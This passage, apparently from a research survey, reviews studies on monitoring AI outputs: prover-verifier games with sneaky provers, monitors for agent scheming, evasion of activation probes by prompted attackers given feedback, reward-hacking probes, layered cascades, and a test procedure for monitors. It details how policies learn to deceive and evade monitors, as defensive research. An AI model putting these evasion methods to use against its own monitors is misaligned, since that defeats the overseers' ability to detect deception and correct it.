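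Observers probably share errors too, although the evidence comes from judges that write verdicts, not from probes on observers. If they do, replacing one observer with another developer's model would restore only part of the lost accuracy.

Screening helped mainly by preventing representation drift, which does not occur in an outside observer, so there is less reason to choose it over penalties. Wong and colleagues' results fit this, since screening brought no benefit with the judges, which also depend only on the text.

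An outside observer also loses the ability to detect introspective lies. It can recognise a false denial only if something in its input or its own knowledge contradicts the denial.

The two kinds of probe also need different checks during training. An operator can detect drift in a self-probe by running it regularly on a fixed set of labelled texts, as in the run where detection fell from 89% to 48%. An observer probe will keep giving the same result on that set even while the policy is learning to evade the probe. The operator has to label fresh answers from the current policy to notice the evasion.

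## Training the monitor and its adversary in turns

Besides using fresh labels from the current policy to detect evasion, an operator can use them to retrain the monitor, let the policy train against the new version, and repeat. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought this method to language models at OpenAI by adapting a 2021 game that had covered only yes-or-no questions.

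The monitor, called the verifier, is a small language model that reads a school maths problem with a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover is a larger model that writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. The same network plays both roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that score highly.

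Kirchner and colleagues begin each round by training a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each. They then train a new prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning. Both networks start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

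The choice of reward made a large difference. In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average score earned −1. A solution above the average earned its margin over the average if it suited its role, and lost the same amount if it did not. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving every unsuitable solution a fixed −2. The helpful and sneaky solutions then developed different styles, and the verifier could probably tell right from wrong by style without checking the maths. With this second reward, a very small classifier could still identify a solution's role late in training. With the first, the classifier's AUROC was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last.

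### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues want the verifier v and the helpful prover h to have two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x, v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution z that any prover of the same kind could write.

They prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are part of an equilibrium exactly when they are complete and sound. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its scores first, the prover responds as well as it can in both roles, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

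The argument for soundness starts from the fact that, at equilibrium, the verifier makes no errors on the solutions the prover actually writes. The sneaky solution to any problem is therefore either correct or a wrong one that scores 0. If some other wrong solution scored above 0, the prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, so this could not be an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution. It also assumes that the prover always earns more for a solution that suits its role than for one that does not, whatever their scores. The reward that worked best in training violates this last assumption. Real networks can compute only some of these functions, and Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

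The proof also assumes that a verifier can classify every solution correctly. This is reasonable for school maths, where the problem and solution contain everything needed to check the answer. The assumption fails when an observer has to judge Marta Lindgren's retirement date without seeing the archive's page, and more rounds of training can't then make that observer both complete and sound.

### How long the exploits took to find

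To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each of five rounds. They counted an attack as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong solutions scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. In another version, the reward was only the verifier's score, and an attack succeeded when fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Successful attacks generally took more training steps against verifiers from later rounds.

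The result depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the compute that went into its initial training.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers and degenerate text |
| One thousandth | Two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
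| Equal | No gain in robustness over the rounds, and accurate but hard-to-read solutions |

The attack ran for at most 8,000 steps, and a longer one might have succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues say their set of attacks is far from complete. They measured how much effort it takes to find an exploit, and increasing that effort is still useful to an operator whose policy trains for a limited time.

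They suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions. The verifier as large as the prover may have failed because its mistakes were easier for such a similar model to predict. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

If the second explanation is right, a frozen copy's mistakes should be the easiest for the generator to anticipate, because the copy has the same size and starting weights as the generator. Comparing verifiers of equal size from different developers would show whether similarity or size causes the problem, but Kirchner and colleagues did not do this.

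Other experiments suggest that the main benefit of a larger monitor is its knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' detectors did worse on text from larger generators, and Wong and colleagues' more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. But a large monitor with fixed weights can still be evaded. Wong and colleagues' policies learned to evade a judge with almost sixty times as many parameters as the policies had. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers had far less compute than the prover but still became more robust, because each round's training data included the errors that had fooled earlier verifiers.

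### The errors that remain

As the verifiers improved, the wrong solutions that still fooled them became more subtle. One from the first round calculates 3 × 60 as 150 and then 150 − 110 as 33. One from a later round works out the cost of painting three rooms in orderly steps, and its only mistake is to divide 1,150 square feet by 400 and get 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

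Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the wrong solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The errors had become confined to one place, where GPT-4 could still find them.

In a pilot study, ten people with one minute per solution caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline, while practice would have hidden part of it. The main study avoided this flaw by randomly assigning solutions to 75 people, with 45 seconds per solution, but it did not include the sneaky prover.

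Even with that caveat, the pattern matters for anyone who relies on human spot checks, because retraining a monitor can reduce the number of falsehoods it misses while making those it still misses harder for a hurried reviewer to notice.

### The cost in accuracy and an attempt to remove it

In the main study, people checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original prover's, and many more of them were correct. A prover trained only for correct answers was even more accurate, but people struggled to judge its solutions, which were long and eventually unintelligible.

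Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%. They propose first training a solver only for correct answers, then freezing its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

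Kim and Lee prove a similar equilibrium theorem, in which completeness requires only that the verifier accept the translator's text whenever the solver's answer is correct. The solver may be wrong, in which case the verifier should reject the text.

In the experiment, the solver and translators had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

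| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating the two roles removed almost all the loss of accuracy. But Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done unusually badly here because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and better organised over two rounds, but Kim and Lee ran no study with people, so it is unknown whether anyone can check them more reliably.

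An operator could in principle place a translator between an untrusted generator and a small observer. But the solver in this experiment got 43% of the problems wrong, and a faithful translator passes on every wrong answer. The safety of the arrangement is therefore limited by how reliably the verifier rejects well-written arguments for false conclusions.

### Monitors of agent transcripts

In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) have since applied the same approach to a monitor for AI agents. The monitor reads the full record of an agent's conversation with a user, including its tool use, and scores it from 0 (benign) to 10 (egregious scheming, where an agent covertly works against the people it serves). They trained an attacker model to conceal scheming that the monitor had caught, then trained the monitor on the concealed cases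 it had missed.

Merkelbach and Hobbhahn tested the retrained monitor against six models not used in the training, three from American companies (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7). They prompted each model to rewrite transcripts so that the monitor would classify them as benign even though the scheming remained. They report that the retrained monitor was substantially harder to deceive. Training against a single attacker also helped against several others and in new domains.

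Both the original and the retrained monitor had correctly flagged every transcript before the rewriting, so the comparison measures robustness to rewriting separately from ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy improved only modestly, including on data unlike the training set. Even a small improvement is reassuring, because a monitor could easily become harder for one attacker to fool but worse at everything else.

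The test does not establish how well the monitor would detect a policy trained to evade it. A prompted model can draw only on what it has already learned about monitors, whereas reinforcement learning can find weaknesses that no model would suggest. One of the six tested models, Qwen3-235B, was also the base for the attacker used in training, so its result is weaker evidence about transfer than the other five. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and stronger models might evade the monitor more often.

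How well a monitor appears to perform can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Davies (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. The monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of the dangerous transcripts, depending on how far reinforcement learning had optimised the attacker. Against different kinds of attack, each at its most effective setting, it missed between 6.4% and 23.0%. All of these attackers had practised on other monitors, so keeping a monitor's scores secret did not prevent evasion.

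Repeated rounds can still greatly reduce the miss rate. In an exercise by UK AISI, the first monitor missed up to 67% of attacks. The best monitor in the third round, whose developers had seen earlier attacks, missed at most 6%.

The variety of attackers seems to matter as well. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) studies detectors for online influence campaigns, which classify behaviour and are not language models. New evaders trained against detectors that no longer changed. In the worst case, they escaped 81% of the time from a detector with static training, 64% from one trained in turns against only one kind of agent, and 23% from one trained with the full method of training in turns. Apollo Research, where Merkelbach did this work as a fellow, wants to run many different attackers in parallel and eventually train both sides together.

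### Prompted evasion of an observer probe

Those monitors read text and give a verdict. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, instead tested a probe that reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as that model processes a conversation from elsewhere, which makes it an observer probe. It detects high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do significant harm or a lot depends on the outcome. Its average AUROC was 0.91 on ordinary test data that differed from its training data.

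Four language models tried to write high-stakes conversations that would not trigger the probe. After each batch, they were told which attempts had worked, with a brief explanation of why. They were not trained for this task and could not see the probe's weights. The table shows how often they succeeded, and its last column covers a second probe, on the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Attacker | First batch | Second half of the rounds | All rounds | All rounds, probe on Qwen3-8B |
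|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 49% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 37% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 11% |

Even GPT-5 rarely succeeded without feedback, but when it received feedback, it evaded the larger observer's probe in most of its later attempts. An operator can therefore protect fairly well against prompted evasion by hiding the probe's verdicts from the generator, although Davies's results suggest that an attacker can learn some of the same things from a substitute.

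All four attackers did better against the smaller observer. Its probe was also weaker to begin with, with an AUROC of 0.85, so larger observers may be harder to evade only because their probes are more accurate. Of the three open models, Llama-3.3-70B was the most successful both against a probe on its own activations and against the probe on Qwen3-8B, so special knowledge of its own network probably contributed little to its success.

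These rates are rough, because they can vary a lot between runs with the same settings and because GPT-5 also judged which conversations were really high-stakes. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels, such as one that counted trouble updating the address on an investment account as high-stakes. The attackers could also choose any high-stakes subject, whereas a generator that has to answer a particular question or convey a particular falsehood has fewer options.

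### Retraining a probe

Blandfort and Graham did not retrain their probe on the conversations it had missed, and no published experiment appears to have trained an observer probe and a generator in turns. The closest work concerns self-probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that used a probe's gradients to train the generator, with the probe either held fixed or updated after every step.

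When the harm probes were fixed, the generators soon learned to satisfy them completely while still complying with harmful requests, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell substantially when the probes were updated, but many of the new responses were broken or empty text, and almost none were open refusals. In the honesty experiments, the model's answers remained coherent. Its honesty score on 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its own beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

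New probes still worked afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harm and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Here, repeated refitting did not cause the loss of detectability that Nanda feared, although longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

This success does not carry over directly to observers. The probe was refitted on the same labelled texts throughout, which helped because the generator's activations on those texts kept changing. An observer's activations on the same texts do not change, so refitting would only produce the same probe. An operator therefore needs new labelled texts in every round, as Kirchner and colleagues had for their verifiers. Software could check their maths answers automatically, but somebody has to look up the claims in a biography.

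Refitting the probe may require few new labels. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), which studied self-probes, found that a refitted probe's detection rate stopped improving once texts by the evading model made up 5% of the probe's training data.

A linear probe also cannot learn new ways to check a text, as a retrained verifier can, so it is harder to train it to catch new kinds of bad text while still catching the old ones. Suppose, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, that good texts are centred at (0, 0) and bad ones at (2, 1), and that the generator then moves its bad texts to (−2, 1). The table shows the share of each kind of bad text that three possible monitors would catch at a false positive rate of 5%.

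| Monitor | Old bad texts, (2, 1) | New bad texts, (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One probe fitted on the new texts only | 0.1% | 72% |
| One probe fitted on both | 26% | 26% |
| Two probes, one for each kind, with an alarm if either fires | 61% | 61% |

With the first monitor, the generator can escape detection by returning to its old texts. Training on both old and new texts prevents this, but a single linear probe then can't use the number on which the two differ from good texts in opposite directions. Keeping the old probe and adding a new one works much better, though each then needs a stricter threshold. The same reasoning may explain why several linear probes improved honesty more than one did, though 100 prompts are too few to be sure that they did.

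Kirchner and colleagues' problem with style also applies to probes. If an engineer takes all the false texts from the adapted generator and all the true ones from an older version, the refitted probe may learn to recognise the adapted generator's style. It would then score well on a test built the same way but flag true sentences by the adapted generator. The training data therefore needs both true and false texts from the adapted generator.

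## Combining monitors and testing them under optimization

Retraining can restore a probe's accuracy, but the share of its alarms that are correct also depends on how rare bad responses are. If 1% of 10,000 responses are bad, a probe with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the 100 bad responses and 99 of the 9,900 good ones, so slightly fewer than half of its alarms are correct. If the generator adapts and detection falls to 30%, the probe flags 30 bad responses and the same 99 good ones, so about 23% of its alarms are correct.

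Alarms fall from 189 to 129, but they would also fall to about 129 if detection had stayed at 90% and the generator had become more honest, writing only 33 bad responses. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read responses the probe did not flag. After successful evasion, 70 of the 9,871 unflagged responses are bad, and a random sample of 500 has a 97% chance of containing at least one. If the generator has become more honest, only about three are bad, and a sample of the same size has about a 15% chance of containing one or more.

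### What a second monitor adds

Two monitors that each miss 30% of bad responses jointly miss 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if they miss the same responses. For the cases in between, let m be the miss rate of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%. The second monitor then catches about a third of what the first one misses, instead of 70%.

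This calculation assumes that the system raises an alarm whenever either monitor does, so false alarms add up too. Two monitors with false positive rates of 1% can together flag up to 198 of the 9,900 good responses. To keep the total at 99, the operator has to make both thresholds stricter, and each monitor then misses more than 30% of the bad responses.

Many operators instead use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks every response and a second monitor that needs more checks only the ones the first flags. The first can have a low threshold because the second will clear most of its false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 responses are bad. A probe flags 99% of the bad responses and 5% of the good ones, and a stronger model flags 90% of the bad responses it checks and 1% of the good ones. If their errors are independent, the stronger model checks 594 responses and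 flags 89 bad ones and 5 good ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, since harmless text that triggers the probe may also trigger the stronger model.

In a cascade, a bad response escapes if either monitor misses it. If the generator learns to evade the probe, and the probe sends only 30% of bad responses to the stronger model, the system catches at most 30% of them, however good the stronger model is. Giving the stronger model a random sample of the responses the probe didn't send would still let most of the missed ones through, but it would eventually reveal that the probe had stopped working.

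### Layered monitoring in practice

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes. The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and response together. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% of the compute of Anthropic's previous classifiers.

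Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe alone was almost as good as the Haiku classifier, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had similar training data. This suggests that activation monitors can make different errors from text classifiers.

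Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous classifiers. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, because even if the new system were no more robust than the old one, testers would have found at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time.

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read Gemini 2.5 Flash's own activations, but only on the user's prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares many designs, and the table shows three. The selected probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window, and the simple linear probe averages over all tokens. The third monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which reads the prompt and classifies it.

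| Type of error | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
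| Missed attacks after another model rewrote the prompt | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens because it uses averaging, as the Grounding Probe also does. Rewriting the short prompts raised the selected probe's miss rate about fivefold, even though the rewriting model received no feedback from the probe.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. A cascade costing roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. The error rate in these comparisons weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as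 heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

Averaging two monitors' scores can work better than letting the second monitor overrule the first. Rathmayr and colleagues found this when they tried both methods with the Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported passages. The average had an F1 of 0.820, compared with 0.792 for LettuceDetect, the better of the two detectors on this measure. They note that nobody has measured how strongly the errors of different kinds of hallucination detector are correlated.

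Anthropic has also greatly reduced the compute needed for written verdicts. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use no probe and instead have Claude write a verdict on each conversation immediately after it responds. Claude reuses the internal results it has already stored for the conversation, so it only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the compute, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report.

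On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they do not count harmful conversations that both missed. The method is meant to catch misuse by users, and it would be a poor check on a generator that was trying to deceive, because the same model writes both the response and the verdict.

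Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when AI agents earn credit for a task without doing what the developer wanted. These probes also read the generator's own activations and caught cases that monitors of the agents' written reasoning missed. Across three open models and three benchmarks, 50–96% of attempts contained this behaviour, including copying solutions from memory against instructions.

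When bad cases are this common, false alarms matter much less. If half of 10,000 attempts are bad, a probe with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Even with a 10% false positive rate, nine in ten alarms would be correct. A developer monitoring such agents can therefore use a much more sensitive threshold than a company monitoring customer chats.

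Monitoring can use more layers, such as the activation probes, reviewing model, investigative agent, automated investigation and human response listed in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But extra layers don't help with texts that never reach the first one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a search of about 141,000 transcripts left out some in which Claude had internet access, including one with a serious incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap in coverage, from May 2025 to April 2026. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts coverage first among the claims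 about a developer's monitors that outside evaluators should test.

The systems from Google, Anthropic and Goodfire do not use observer probes, which need more computation than probes on the generator itself. The generator computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds little computation, but an observer probe requires running a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In a cascade, an observer probe therefore makes more sense as the second monitor, unless the operator has no access to the generator's activations.

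### A test procedure for an observer probe

Google and Anthropic tested their systems mainly against users who wrote difficult prompts. An operator needs a different test to find out how well an observer probe works against a generator that adapts to it.

The test needs labels that do not depend on the probe. For a biography of Marie Curie, a person could label the text by checking it against reference works. The labels should not come from the observer, or from the model that labelled the probe's training data, because the labels and the probe could then share the same errors. Labelling errors distort the results most when bad responses are rare. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of good responses as bad, a set of 10,000 responses with 100 bad ones will have 199 labelled as bad, and even a perfect probe will seem to miss about half of them. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, the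 same labeller would make a perfect probe seem to miss only about 1%.

The operator then adapts a generator to the probe under a stated budget, which should specify whether the generator is prompted, sampled repeatedly or trained, how many of its responses are scored, whether it sees the scores or only the alarms, and how far, in nats, it may move from its starting version. A claim that a probe withstood an attack means little without these details. Anthropic reports that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The operator should also try several kinds of attack, since Davies found that the choice of attack can greatly change the measured miss rate.

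The operator should repeat the training with several random seeds and also train a control generator without the probe in its reward. Any training changes how a generator writes, and this alone can make a probe less accurate, so only the drop in accuracy beyond the control's is evidence of evasion.

Next, the operator measures detection on new responses at a fixed false positive rate. The AUROC can make a large drop in detection look small. If the scores of good and bad texts follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in detection from 90% to 30% at a 1% false positive rate lowers the AUROC only from 0.995 to 0.90. The operator has to measure the false positive rate on the adapted generator's own good texts, and needs many of them. Ten false alarms among 1,000 good texts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

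By sweeping the thresholds again, the operator can see how much detection they could recover without refitting the probe. In the bell-curve example, bringing detection back to 90% would mean flagging 30% of the good texts, or about 3,000 in the set of 10,000 instead of 99. If the adapted generator's good texts also score lower than before, the old threshold flags fewer than 1% of them, and the operator can lower it without exceeding the original false positive rate.

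The operator should also count undetected bad responses, because the detection rate alone can be misleading. In the original example, 10 of 100 bad responses escape detection before adaptation. If the adapted generator writes only 10 bad responses and 7 escape, the detection rate falls from 90% to 30%, but users receive 7 undetected bad responses instead of 10.

Two further measurements help explain any loss. One uses a probe refitted on the adapted generator's texts and tested on prompts not used for fitting. The other uses a probe on an observer that comes from a different developer and had no influence on the training. If the operator used that second observer to choose training settings or decide when to stop, it is no longer an independent check.

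| Result at the same false positive rate | Most likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The original probe still works | The generator found no effective evasion within the budget | Try a larger budget |
| Detection falls just as much in the control | Training changed the writing in ways unrelated to the probe | Refit on recent texts |
| A new threshold restores detection | All scores have shifted, but bad texts still score higher than good ones | Reset the threshold regularly |
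| Only the refitted probe works | The old direction failed, but the observer's activations still separate the texts | Add the new probe to the old one |
| The refitted probe fails, but the second observer works | The first observer lacks relevant knowledge, or a linear probe cannot use it | Add or switch to the second observer |
| Every probe fails | These observers cannot judge the texts with the information they have | Supply documents or use human checkers |

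The results apply to the generator in the test, and a newer one may be harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An operator should therefore repeat the test for each new generator.

### The price of a held-out monitor

Keeping a monitor out of training preserves an independent check, but the developer then can't use that monitor for reward. The choice is hard when one monitor is clearly better than the others, because reinforcement learning with a weaker detector can produce a policy that mostly lies, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Suppose one detector catches 95% of lies and another catches 70%. Training with the better detector is more likely to produce an honest policy, but leaves only the weaker one to confirm it. If the developer trains with the weaker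 detector instead, the policy may learn to lie, but the developer has a better chance of finding out.

A held-out monitor can also lose some of its independence if the developer discards every policy it rejects. Suppose 20% of training runs produce an honest policy, 75% produce a dishonest one that the monitor catches, and 5% produce a dishonest one that it misses. A developer who restarts until a policy passes will end up with a dishonest one 20% of the time. If only 1% of runs produced an honest policy and 5% still produced a dishonest one that the monitor missed, that figure would rise to 83%. Restarting still exerts much less pressure than training against the monitor, because the policy never receives the monitor's scores. But after several rejections, the developer should look for the cause of the dishonesty before trying again.

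Secrecy protects a monitor against trial and error. GPT-5 rarely evaded Blandfort and Graham's observer probe before receiving feedback. 凤凰网 reports that using Claude's self-assessment to block messages immediately would have lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block what to change. Anthropic therefore runs the self-assessment in the background and looks for accounts with repeated serious flags, but a background monitor cannot stop the first harmful response.

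Secrecy is much less useful if the hidden monitor shares errors with the one used in training, as Wong and colleagues found for judges from different companies. Return to two monitors that each miss 30% of bad texts, and let the generator learn to write only bad texts that the training monitor misses. If these are typical of the texts it missed before, the hidden monitor misses a share of

m + ρ(1 − m)

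If the two monitors' errors are independent, the hidden monitor still misses 30% of the texts that evade the monitor used in training. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 65%, even though the generator never received a score from it. The real figure could be higher or lower, because training may favour some of the missed texts over others.

A developer can estimate the correlation before training by running both monitors on the same labelled bad texts. If each misses 300 out of 1,000 and they share 195 misses, the correlation is 0.5. This can change which monitor is worth holding out. A monitor that misses 40% of bad texts, but whose errors are independent of the training monitor's, would still miss about 40% after the generator had adapted. The held-out monitor in the example, which missed only 30% before training, would then miss 65%.
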